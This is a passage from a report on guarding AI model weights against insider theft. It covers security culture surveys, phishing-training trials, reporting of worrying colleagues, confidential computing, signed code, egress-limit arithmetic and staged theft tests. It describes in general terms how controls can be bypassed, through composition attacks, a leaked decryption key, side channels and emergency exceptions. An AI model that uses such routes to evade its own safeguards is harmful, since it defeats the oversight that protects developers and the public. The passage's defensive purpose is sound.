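Security culture means the shared beliefs and habits that decide how staff treat security when nobody is checking. The IAEA has a model of it for nuclear sites, which it adapted from its work on safety after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The model draws on the work of Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist. He argued that visible behaviour and documents rest on the values that leaders profess, and that both rest on assumptions that people hold without discussing them. The IAEA divides its own model into five parts. The last column applies them to an AI developer:

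| Part of the model, from the base up | What it contains | What it might look like at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and attitudes | A credible threat exists; security is important | Engineers accept that a colleague could steal the weights |
| Principles | Five, including leadership and learning | The company says it will delay a launch to fix a serious weakness |
| Leadership behaviour | Eight characteristics, including decision making and oversight | Executives wait for a second approver like everyone else |
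| Management systems | Seventeen, including training and clear roles | A contract sets out the security duties of cloud technicians |
| Personnel behaviour | Five, including vigilance and following procedures | An approver phones to check an odd request |

According to the IAEA, an effective security culture can only be built on strong beliefs about threats. This is plausible for vigilance, because people rarely look for something they think doesn't exist. But these beliefs seem to matter less for some controls than the IAEA suggests. The CIA programmers shared passwords even though they understood the threat, and the crew at Barksdale found the warheads without suspecting anything.

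The model also includes little about how to use culture against insiders. Khripunov (2017) noted that the IAEA's guide to insider threats mentions security culture several times without giving specifics. He tried to supply step-by-step guidance based on the model's 30 characteristics and the more than 300 indicators that illustrate them.

### How a site assesses itself

A self-assessment starts with a team of staff from different departments, sometimes with an outside expert. The team usually runs an anonymous survey followed by interviews, and also reads documents and watches people work. Participation is voluntary. Survey respondents say how much they agree with statements such as "Security is a clearly recognized value in the organization".

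In an IAEA example, many respondents agree with that statement and many disagree. The team considers several explanations, including a divide between security staff and everyone else, and slow adjustment by new employees. After more interviews, it rejects those two and attributes the split to poor communication and senior managers who fail to act as role models. Letting senior people and important visitors skip tiresome checks can cause such a split, because lower-level staff then conclude that the checks don't matter.

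The team reports its findings as green, yellow or red. The IAEA avoids more precise scores because it thinks they could be misleading.

A single colour rating for a company's survey results can hide the answers of the people who matter most. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 40 of whom are machine-room technicians, and everyone except the technicians believes that someone might try to steal the weights. In a survey, 96% of staff would agree that the threat exists, and the developer might well rate itself green. The developer should therefore report results separately for the people who carry out each control, as long as the groups are big enough to keep answers anonymous. If the technicians work for a cloud company, the survey may not include them.

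### Whether the scores predict anything

The IAEA acknowledges that its indicators cannot reveal underlying attitudes, that people commonly behave differently when watched, and that staff who assess their own organization are likely to have biases. Insider thefts are also so rare that a site could rate itself green or red for decades without an event to show whether the rating was right.

Safety research has more events to study. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared safety-culture surveys at American nuclear power plants with the plants' performance records and found modest correlations, which suggests that such surveys can measure something real. But a plant's recent troubles could also have lowered its survey scores, and safety records contain breakdowns and mistakes, not thefts by people trying to avoid notice. The study therefore only weakly supports using a culture score to predict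 whether an approver would stop a thief.

A survey is more useful for finding specific problems. If half the approvers say they have never refused a request and would not know whom to tell if they did, the developer has a problem to fix, whether or not the overall colour rating predicts anything.

### Phishing training at a hospital system

The best evidence on mass security training comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link or give up a password. Employers can easily measure how often staff fall for it by sending fake phishing emails and counting the clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, over eight months in 2023.

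The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950. Everyone received one fake email a month, drawn from ten designs. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page. Each group's page gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just received, as either plain text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

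Training reduced clicks by an average of 1.7 percentage points. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between the emails, the odds of clicking were about 9.5% lower for the trained groups. The choice of email mattered far more:

| Subject of the fake email | Share who clicked, no training | Share who clicked, range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Login to an account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
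| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Lowering the click rate by 1.7 percentage points does little to stop an attacker who needs only one click. If ten people receive a phishing email and each independently has a 30% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 97%. If training lowers each person's chance to 28.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 96%. Export approvals are less exposed to this problem if the system assigns one approver, because the thief can't try ten at once.

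The trial also shows why the training did so little. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than others in the interactive groups. Ho and colleagues think the exercise may have taught them something, because completing the plain text brought no such benefit. But employees chose whether to finish, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to do so. The trial mainly tested a web page that employees could close, so it is weaker evidence about an hour of practice that an employer schedules and supervises.

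The hospital system's compulsory annual course did no better. People who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it over a year before. However, everyone studied had been due to take the course at some point, so this comparison could not detect a benefit that never faded.

Other trials also give little reason for optimism about training. Lain and colleagues, in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training pages clicked phishing links more often than those who didn't. In a smaller later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training brought a small improvement, but an email that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well. This suggests that the reminder helped people and the lesson itself added little. The study also found that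 training could leave employees misinformed or overconfident.

Security staff should be cautious about applying any of this to model weights. Most office workers already know that phishing exists, but a technician may never have heard that anyone steals model weights. A first explanation could therefore help the technician more than another phishing training page helps an office worker. On the other hand, a request from a dishonest colleague may have none of the visible clues that fake emails often contain.

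### Reasons, reminders and forgetting

None of these phishing trials compared giving staff a rule with giving them the rule and its reason. *It's Not All About Me* (Adam Grant and David Hofmann, 2011) came closer, with a hospital experiment on hand washing that placed different signs beside soap and gel dispensers. Staff used more soap and gel when the sign said that clean hands prevent patients from catching diseases. A sign saying that clean hands protect the staff themselves had no significant effect, and neither did a slogan that gave no reason. So a reason can help, but people have to find it convincing. Doctors and nurses may have doubted that they would get ill. A technician may similarly doubt that a spy would target him, but accept that a stolen model could help someone hurt other people.

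People may respond to a reason without considering it. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the only reason was that the person had to make copies, which explains nothing. Approvers may react to an engineer's justification in the same way. Teaching them why the rule exists may make them more willing to follow it, but they also need practice in judging whether an engineer's reason makes sense.

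Both experiments measured what people did soon after they learned the reason, but the benefits of security training seem to fade quickly. In studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, people did better on security quizzes immediately after training but were back to their old level after four to five months. In another study the benefit disappeared after one month. If those results apply to approvers, an annual course would leave them unprepared for most of the year.

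A short reminder at the moment of decision may stay effective longer because staff don't have to remember it. An approval page could display the question "Who else has confirmed that this project needs these weights?" just above the button. A seal inspector's form could show a photograph of one mark to look for. The developer should change the question or picture regularly, or people will stop noticing it. The developer should also keep reminders for the few steps that matter most, since too many warnings can cause stress and what researchers call security fatigue.

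### When colleagues notice something

Training can also teach people to report a colleague who worries them. In a study of computer sabotage at organizations that run critical infrastructure, supervisors or co-workers had noticed worrying behaviour by 97% of the insiders before the attack. Bunn and Sagan, who cite the study, say the organizations ignored the signs.

The figure shows that warnings were available, but not how useful they would have been. Investigators looked at these people after they had done something terrible, when an old argument or a missed shift can look like a warning. The study also gives no count of harmless employees who worry their colleagues. If 3% of a company's 5,000 staff do so in a year and one of them is a saboteur, the company has about 150 people to consider. A colleague's report, like a flag in a log, should therefore lead first to a quiet check.

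In the best-known American failure, many people had noticed the signs. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in November 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and supervisors. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, give several reasons why nobody stopped him:

- The process for removing an officer was slow and cumbersome, and the army needed psychiatrists.
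- His formal reviews were positive despite his poor work. More detailed notes stayed at each base, which destroyed them when an officer moved on.
- His colleagues knew that he would soon transfer to Fort Hood and become someone else's responsibility.
- Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory.
- Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he was writing to a suspected terrorist. Each thought the other was monitoring the messages.

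More awareness training would have done little about most of these failures. Hasan's colleagues needed a procedure they could start without months of trouble, and the two FBI-led offices needed to know which of them was responsible. Sharif Mobley's fellow union members also had a duty to report him, but apparently none did.

Camp and Williams looked at how well reporting worked in ten spy cases and seven cases of insiders at nuclear or radiological sites. They found a strong reporting culture in three of the spy cases, two of which ended well for investigators, and in none of the nuclear cases. Seventeen hand-picked cases can't show how much reporting helps in general, but individual cases show where it can fail. In 1979 David Learned Dale, a temporary worker at a nuclear plant in North Carolina, came in with the night shift although he worked days, and stole uranium. His colleagues didn't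 question why he was there, though they could have asked without knowing anything about uranium. At a Russian isotope factory, the thief was the director, who ordered staff to falsify customs forms, so staff could not usefully have reported the theft to him.

A good report is useless if the person who receives it does nothing. Glenn Michael Souther's former wife told Navy officials in 1982 that he was spying for the Soviet Union. They didn't take her seriously, and he kept spying for about three more years. The FBI caught John Walker because it acted on his former wife's report.

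Researchers at a Pentagon personnel-security centre later developed an improved reporting system built around a short list of specific behaviours. A developer could write a similar list for its own staff: asking for weights that a project doesn't need, trying to get a colleague to skip a check, or staying alone with equipment that requires two people. Without a list, employees told to "report anything suspicious" must each decide what counts. Employees should have at least two people to report to, one of them outside their chain of command. Whoever receives a report should tell the employee who made it that someone has looked into it.

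Staff may find it easier to report a friend if doing so could get the friend help. Someone who would never call a colleague a possible traitor might still say that he has seemed desperate since he missed a promotion. In the sabotage study, 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Bunn and Sagan argue that organizations can reduce such grievances quite cheaply by addressing complaints and dealing with managers who bully.

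### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Espionage training can also teach people to suspect the wrong colleagues. A course with many examples of foreign spies may lead staff to watch colleagues with accents. The large AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. According to Mint, some Trump administration officials have called technology companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability. The arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, who has not been convicted, will probably add to suspicion of foreign staff.

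This would be unfair to the large majority who have done nothing wrong, and also poor security. Walker, Souther and Robert Hanssen were all Americans with security clearances. A colleague who thought of spies as foreigners would have paid less attention to them.

Foreign governments put pressure on their citizens abroad, especially those with family at home. Defenders of closer scrutiny can cite this, but it also means that these employees may be the first to learn of an attempt to steal the weights. An engineer whose brother has had a visit from the secret police is unlikely to tell his employer if he expects to lose his access or his job. A developer could promise that anyone who promptly reports an approach will keep their position while the company looks into it, and could offer legal help or a temporary move to other work at the same pay.

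Some existing rules try to focus on jobs and conduct. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with an exception for some national security posts. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of espionage prosecutions, and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bases its duty to report foreign contacts on how close a job comes to the protected models, so the duty applies equally to an American and a Chinese engineer in the same post. Such a rule can still affect staff unequally, because an engineer who calls her parents in Shanghai every week has far more foreign contacts to declare than one whose family lives in Ohio. A form that lets her declare regular family contact once would remove much of that burden.

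The opposite danger arose at Fort Hood, where some officers kept quiet about Hasan because they were afraid of seeming prejudiced. A list of specific behaviours helps with this too, because an employee can report that a colleague tried to take a drive out of the machine room without mentioning where he was born.

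## Technical limits that hold whatever staff understand

Staff forget their training, colleagues keep quiet, and a technician who works for another company may never get a briefing. A developer can respond by depending less on its staff. If the machines that hold the weights can send data out only very slowly, a thief who fools an approver still needs months to copy them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's 2024 report, argues for hardening every interface to the weights, including those that insiders use, so that nobody can take or change the weights alone.

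### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest step is to reduce what needs guarding. A developer first finds every copy of the weights, deletes the ones nobody needs, and moves the rest to a few monitored systems. It then withdraws access from everyone whose work doesn't require it.

Copies of model weights can be hard to find. RAND warns that training leaves intermediate versions behind and that researchers make temporary copies and forget them. It cites a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose laptop held records on 17.5 million veterans and service members and was later stolen. In the conference talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, though she expected developers to end this. RAND (2024) listed reducing the number of copies and authorized people among several measures that developers could adopt within a year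 but had not widely adopted.

The clean-up still depends on someone understanding what a copy is worth. An engineer may dismiss a version saved late in training as scrap, although it could be almost as capable as the finished model.

### Using the weights without seeing them

Most researchers need a model's answers, not its files. They can send questions to a program on the protected machines, which runs the model and returns only the answers. Researchers who study the model's internals can request particular measurements from the program instead of copying the files to their own computers.

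This removes many requests for access, but every answer the model gives reveals a little about the weights. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the table that turns tokens into numbers. RAND's experts disagreed on whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, calling it everything from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A thief can also train an imitation on the model's answers, a method called distillation, without needing the weights. Limiting how many questions each person can ask slows both attacks.

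### Encrypted computation and attestation

Encrypted weights are exposed while a chip computes with them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are still too slow for large models. Confidential computing instead decrypts the weights inside a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how such a system could run a finished model. In the version with the strongest protection, only the accelerator can decrypt anything:

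1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a separate key service.
2. When the accelerator starts, its hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads.
3. The hardware signs these hashes with a secret built into it. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.
5. If they match, the service releases the key to the protected area and nowhere else.
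6. The accelerator decrypts the weights, runs the model, and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

An administrator who controls the rest of the machine can only pass encrypted data back and forth. He can't attach a debugging tool to read the memory, because the hardware disables such tools. These limits hold whether or not he knows what a thief might do. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the developer might have no direct access to the weights from the start of training.

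Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. If someone adds a malicious program to the approved list, the key service will release the key to it. Anyone who operates the cloud system's administrative controls for copying virtual machines and changing security policies may also be able to get around the protection. An unencrypted backup of the weights elsewhere would defeat the protection completely.

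Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell confidential computing, but their services provide only some of the guarantees this design needs. Thiergart and colleagues also find gaps in current accelerators. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so the accelerator can't enforce them alone. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes that dependence. But chip makers have to build such features in before production, and the draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

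### Signed code only

The SL5 draft's ban on unsigned code near the weights works in a similar way. Engineers write a program, others test and review it, and an authorized person adds a digital signature. The accelerator checks the signature and runs only signed programs. A thief therefore can't run his own copying program with just an administrator's password.

An insider may still be able to misuse approved programs. For example, one signed operation might move a block of numbers within memory, and another might send results to the user. Each is harmless alone, but run in the wrong order they could send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators lack mechanisms to prevent it. They suggest having the chip enforce an approved sequence of operations, or merging operations into larger units that somebody has checked for leaks.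 Neither approach is proven for the full range of a developer's work, and their draft lists feasibility as an open question.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

An egress limit is designed to work even if the other controls have failed. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. That is 8 × 10¹² bits, and the time to send them depends only on the speed of the connection:

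- At 1 gigabit per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 1 megabit per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. The cap would work equally well whether the thief was a hacker, a dishonest engineer or an engineer acting out of fear.

The margin shrinks quickly if the model is smaller or the developer compresses it, for example by storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight:

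| Egress limit | 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 100 billion parameters, 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 4.6 days |

To compress the weights himself, a thief would have to run a program on the system that holds them, which the rule on signed code should prevent. But developers often compress their own models to run them more cheaply, and he could take the compressed version.

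Extra copies also reduce the margin. If ten sites each hold the full model and each can send 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in about nine days.

The cap must be high enough to carry legitimate traffic. If a token takes four bytes as plain text, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for many research teams. A public service producing ten million tokens a second would need 320 megabits per second, at which someone could copy out the whole trillion-parameter model in about seven hours. A strict cap therefore suits internal research much better than a popular product.

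The SL5 draft assumes that a model is far larger than the outputs its users need, and calls for other controls where this isn't true. It suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from answers, or by combining results, before they leave. It doesn't set a number for the bandwidth cap.

A cap only delays a theft, so somebody still has to notice it. Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads. In that time, a thief could take six copies of the trillion-parameter model at 1 megabit per second. The developer should therefore track the total data leaving each week as well as its speed, and investigate when the work doesn't account for all of it.

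### Ways around the cap

The trillion-parameter model occupies one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An egress limit does not stop someone from walking out with that drive. The limit can even make drives more common, because any transfer too large for the network has to go by courier.

Encrypting the drives helps only if the key stays secret. A thief who has an encrypted drive needs to get only the key past the bandwidth cap, and a typical 256-bit key passes through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than a thousandth of a second. RAND makes a similar point about side channels, such as the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. Many experts consider them too slow for stealing a whole model, but they could carry a key.

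Data can also leave by other connections. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, which interviewed cyber and hardware security experts, points to the separate networks that operators use to manage their machines. A cap on the main connection doesn't cover those. Even air-gapped networks, which have no intended outside connection, can leak. One expert told RAND that automated tests of such networks in classified settings found about 300 unintended communications a year. This is one person's figure, but it suggests that developers should keep checking that supposedly isolated systems are in fact isolated.

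An egress limit also does not protect research ideas. Thiergart noted that an important algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code, which would get through any usable limit immediately.

### What developers have built so far

In its May 2025 report, Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" and did not publish the limit. It expected to lower the limit over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. Anthropic said that installing the controls had already forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which made it better at detecting intrusions. It thought it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks.

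The SL5 draft would keep weights in Weight Enclaves, small isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Experiments that AI models design and run would take place outside the enclaves, on confined machines without direct access to the weights. No enclave could connect directly to another. These are plans for 2028 or 2029.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers for running trained models at SL5, using data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND says developers could build these centers now with proven technology, but that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would narrow their use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

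Common standards are also at an early stage. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which analyses threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations.

### Where people come back in

Even a highly automated system needs people when something changes or breaks:

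| Event | Why someone has to step in | What that person needs to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the egress limit | A new project sends more data | How quickly a thief could take the weights at the new speed |
| Approving code | Researchers need a new program | Whether it could hide weights in its output |
| Repairing hardware | An accelerator fails | Which parts and settings keep the weights secret |
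| Restoring a service | Customers or researchers can't use the model | That someone may have caused the outage on purpose |
| Recovering a key | The hardware that stored it has died | Why the people asking for the key need it |

Any increase in the cap should require dual authorization, but the second approver may not know whether 100 megabits per second is a lot. The approval page could show that this speed is enough to steal the smallest version of the model in about an hour.

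Approving code is harder. A reviewer can read every line of a program and still miss the few that hide numbers in its output. The reviewer can also approve a harmless version while the system signs a different one. The Bybit theft succeeded because people signed an instruction they couldn't read. AI models can help with the review, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to mislead the models.

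Security rules are hardest to follow in an emergency. RAND describes how an attacker could disrupt an important service and wait for staff to connect a debugging device to a system that is supposed to stay isolated. The engineers would be trying to help, and the device might well fix the fault. RAND also notes that systems requiring several approvals commonly have a separate route for urgent access, which is often more neglected and less secure than the normal one. A developer can prepare by keeping debugging equipment inside the isolated area and having a spare system ready, so that fewer faults require an exception.

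Key recovery creates a similar problem. If the only key is inside an accelerator, a hardware failure could lock the developer out of the model. A backup key guards against this, but a thief can falsely claim that the hardware has failed and ask for the backup. Making the backup a quorum key would force the thief to persuade more than one person.

### A smaller group with more power

With technical limits in place, some staff don't need to understand the threat, but others need to understand it better. A guard doesn't need to know why a drive matters if it holds only encrypted files and nobody at the site can get the key. But the person who approves programs for the enclave needs to know far more than an ordinary export approver, because one bad program could run on every accelerator there.

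Relying on a few specialist reviewers rather than many engineers is usually a good trade. Suppose 300 engineers could request exports and approve each other's requests, and the company replaces exports with programs that 12 specialists review. Training each specialist for a week would take 12 weeks of working time, while giving all 300 engineers the same training would take nearly six years. The company can also choose the specialists for their skill and give them enough time to read the programs.

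The same 12 people become obvious targets for bribery and blackmail. Nevo suggests that key staff who could undermine security on their own may need special protection in the future. It would be better if nobody had that power, but in a small team one person may be the only one who really understands part of the system, in which case a second reviewer's approval adds little.

Skill is also hard to maintain when people rarely use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle what the machine can't, so those people get little practice. They also find it hard to keep watching a system that almost never goes wrong. The same could happen to an engineer who raises an egress limit twice a year or recovers a key once in five years. She may just follow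 a checklist, and if the request is false, she may not know which step should make her stop.

Regular practice can help. Staff could rehearse a key recovery with a small model whose weights are worthless, taking turns so that more than one person knows how to do it. They could also do some routine code reviews without AI help. The developer would have to accept slower work to maintain a skill it hopes to need rarely.

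### What isolation costs

Strict isolation slows research. An engineer who finds an error normally changes a line and tries again. In a Weight Enclave, each attempt would need testing and a signature. If that took four hours and the engineer needed ten attempts, fixing the error would take at least 40 hours. The engineer could do some of the work outside the enclave with a less sensitive model, but some faults appear only in the protected one.

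Training across several sites would suffer more. The sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model, and sending a terabyte would take 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may prove infeasible under their draft. They mention a speculative alternative for one kind of training, exchanging updates once a day on physical drives, which would need couriers and people to check the drives.

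Thiergart said in 2025 that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that engineers don't want to move to remote data centres. She also asked whether a company could still run models for users under SL5. RAND's 2026 design suggests that a company could serve a few users with narrow needs, but probably couldn't run a mass-market service that changes every week.

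According to Nevo, companies invest too little in security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and because heavy spending on security can put them behind rivals that spend less. He estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks the government should help build them. Requiring every developer to adopt such measures would have drawbacks. In a report on how governments could promote AI security, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep out small firms.

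The SL5 Task Force's compromise is to prepare now and let each developer decide later, aiming to be able to switch to full protection within six months. This avoids slowing research for years before the threat justifies it. But the weights are less protected in the meantime, and switching can't retrieve a copy someone has already taken. Staff would also have to learn to work under isolation quickly, probably during a crisis.

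Isolation can be so inconvenient that it weakens security. Researchers who wait days for each approval may press for exceptions or keep an unofficial copy on a machine where they can work faster. A developer could reduce this risk by isolating its most capable models first and leaving early experiments on ordinary systems. Someone would then have to decide when an experiment had become valuable enough to isolate, and would need to understand what a thief could do with it.

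## Testing whether the controls work

A developer can test whether its staff would notice a theft by staging a harmless simulated one. Its ordinary records can't show this, because they show only that an approver clicked a button, somebody copied a seal number onto a form, or an employee finished a course. A company could check off all 262 controls in RAND's SL3 framework and still not know how often its approvers refuse a bad request.

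Records are sometimes wrong even about whether a step took place. In 2005 the DOE Office of Inspector General found that guards at the Oak Ridge nuclear sites had spent about 40% less time on combat refresher training than the approved plan required. For some guards, the contractor had reported the planned hours instead of the actual hours, so their training reports would have matched the plan.

### Staging a harmless theft

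The test team first needs a dummy model, a set of files with the size and name of real weights but filled with random numbers. If someone lets the dummy out, the company loses nothing. The team can then use it in several kinds of test:

| Test | What the team does | What staff should do | What could spoil the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to refuse | A volunteer engineer asks to export a model that his project doesn't need | Refuse and tell the security team | The engineer gives a silly reason that no thief would use |
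| An altered seal | An examiner opens the case around an empty drive and closes it again | Reject the seal and leave the drive disconnected | Someone tells the inspector which shipment to watch |
| A planted log entry | A test account reads a different dummy file each day | Connect the entries and investigate | The account has "test" in its name |
| A consenting insider | An employee spends weeks trying to get the dummy out with only his normal access | Stop or report him before it leaves | Managers steer him towards a route they know is well guarded |

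To test the log, the team should read the dummy file and let the system record the access as usual. The team shouldn't type a false entry into the log, because nobody could then fully trust the log as evidence.

As with seal inspectors, the team also needs to count the honest requests and intact seals that staff wrongly reject during the same period.

### What to count

An approver who refuses a bad request also needs to report it, because a thief whose refused request goes unreported can ask someone else. Suppose approvers refuse 14 of 20 planted requests, or 70%, but report only six. If a thief tries three approvers, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

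The team should also measure how long staff take to notice each test. Finding a planted log entry after two days would be soon enough if the egress limit makes a theft take three months, but far too late if the weights could be copied out in two hours.

An exercise can continue after the first report to test whether a developer's investigators search the records or accept the employee's promise. This would be useful because Google's investigator closed Linwei Ding's case after Ding signed a statement.

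### Safeguards for staff

Bunn and Sagan warn that realistic tests of insider protections are very difficult. A surprise test can compromise safety or endanger the testers, while a test that staff know about doesn't show how they normally behave. At a nuclear site, the people being surprised may carry guns. A planted export request is far less dangerous, but a tester who pulls a drive from a rack in a guarded building should carry a letter of authorization and stop as soon as anyone confronts them.

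The developer should tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, without saying when. It should rule out bribes, romance and threats to families, which could do real harm, so it can't realistically test coercion. A volunteer approver can still rehearse the duress signal. Staff who miss a planted anomaly should hear about it privately the same day and get more practice.

Tests also give a real thief an excuse, because he can claim to be testing. Staff should treat the incident as real until they have called the test leader on a number they looked up themselves. Before each round, the test team should give someone outside the security department a list of everything it plans to plant. Otherwise a thief on the team could later claim that a real theft was an exercise.

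Tests in a rented data centre need the cloud company's permission. If its managers tell their technicians the date, the results will be worthless, so the contract should limit who may know it.

### The exercises at Y-12

On 26 June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear plant defended it against mock attackers in four scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

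According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two guards who took part in a performance test had watched the simulations the day before. They denied that this had affected their actions, but anyone who had seen the simulations could tell from certain early events which scenario had begun. The Inspector General concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

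Inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, replaced less prepared guards with better ones, and parked trucks where the defenders could use them for cover. Guards had also allegedly sabotaged the laser equipment that registered simulated gunshots, by removing its batteries or smearing mud or Vaseline over the sensors, so that it would not record them as killed.

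Bunn and Sagan present these practices as established fact. They add that the security contractor, Wackenhut, received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in exercises up to 2003. The evidence for the older claims is weaker than their account suggests. Inspectors found the witnesses credible but found no documents that supported or refuted their claims. Two employees named by witnesses denied passing on secret details. They said training naturally concentrated on the same weak points as the exercises, which a guard might mistake for a tip-off.

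Wackenhut both helped plan the exercises and took part in them, and its fee depended partly on its performance. Even an honest company would find it hard to keep its planners from helping its guards. POGO's *Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test* reports that witnesses to a test run by an Energy Department inspection team called the guards' results "pretty ugly". POGO relied on unnamed sources, so this is only weak evidence that the guards did worse when outsiders ran the test.

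### A test paper in a patrol car

Nine years later, a written test at Y-12 leaked too. In August 2012, a month after protesters broke into the site, Energy Department inspectors came to assess the guards. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's knowledge test in the patrol car of the guard official escorting him.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how it got there. The inspectors had sent the test by encrypted email to "trusted agents", people allowed to know about a test in advance, and asked them to check it for accuracy. The federal security official at the site said commenting on it was not his role. The company that ran the plant forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, who was not a trusted agent, and he sent it to two of his officers.

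By the next day, one of those officers was describing it at a meeting as revised "job knowledge questions". He then emailed it to the shift captains, and copies with the answers spread to the guards. He wrote in the email, "It would not be a good idea for these to be left lying around", and added that guards shouldn't have the questions in hand during an audit.

Everyone at the guard company denied any intention to cheat. The Inspector General doubted this but had no direct evidence against it. The supervisors said they hadn't noticed the header, which clearly marked the document as a test. If that is true, they passed around a security document without reading the top of the page, which is also worrying.

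The leak happened partly because federal officials at many sites knew too little about the guards' work to check the questions themselves, so the department asked the contractors to check them. An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. For example, an outside auditor who doesn't know what a normal export request looks like may ask the approvers' manager to check that the fake ones are realistic.

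Even without the leak, the test would have measured whether guards could state the procedure, not whether they followed it. A guard who silences an alarm without looking outside may know that he is supposed to look.

### The missile officers' perfect scores

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency exam. Investigators found exam material on officers' phones during a drug inquiry. The phones showed possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013, which the exam results had not revealed.

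At the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said that investigators had reviewed 88 exam-cheating cases and confirmed 79. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, the 79 comprised 71 officers who had sent or received exam material, three who had asked for it without success, and five who had known about the cheating and not reported it.

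Wilson said that none of them had needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90%, but officers felt they had to score 100% because commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide promotions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the investigators reported that leaders had pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for officers who might fall short.

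The retest supports Wilson's claim. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reported that 472 officers across the missile force retook the exam and 95.6% passed, about the same as in previous years. Most evidently knew the material well enough. But a commander can learn little about who is good at the job from an exam that nearly everyone passes, and at Malmstrom a perfect score could mean only that an officer's friends had helped.

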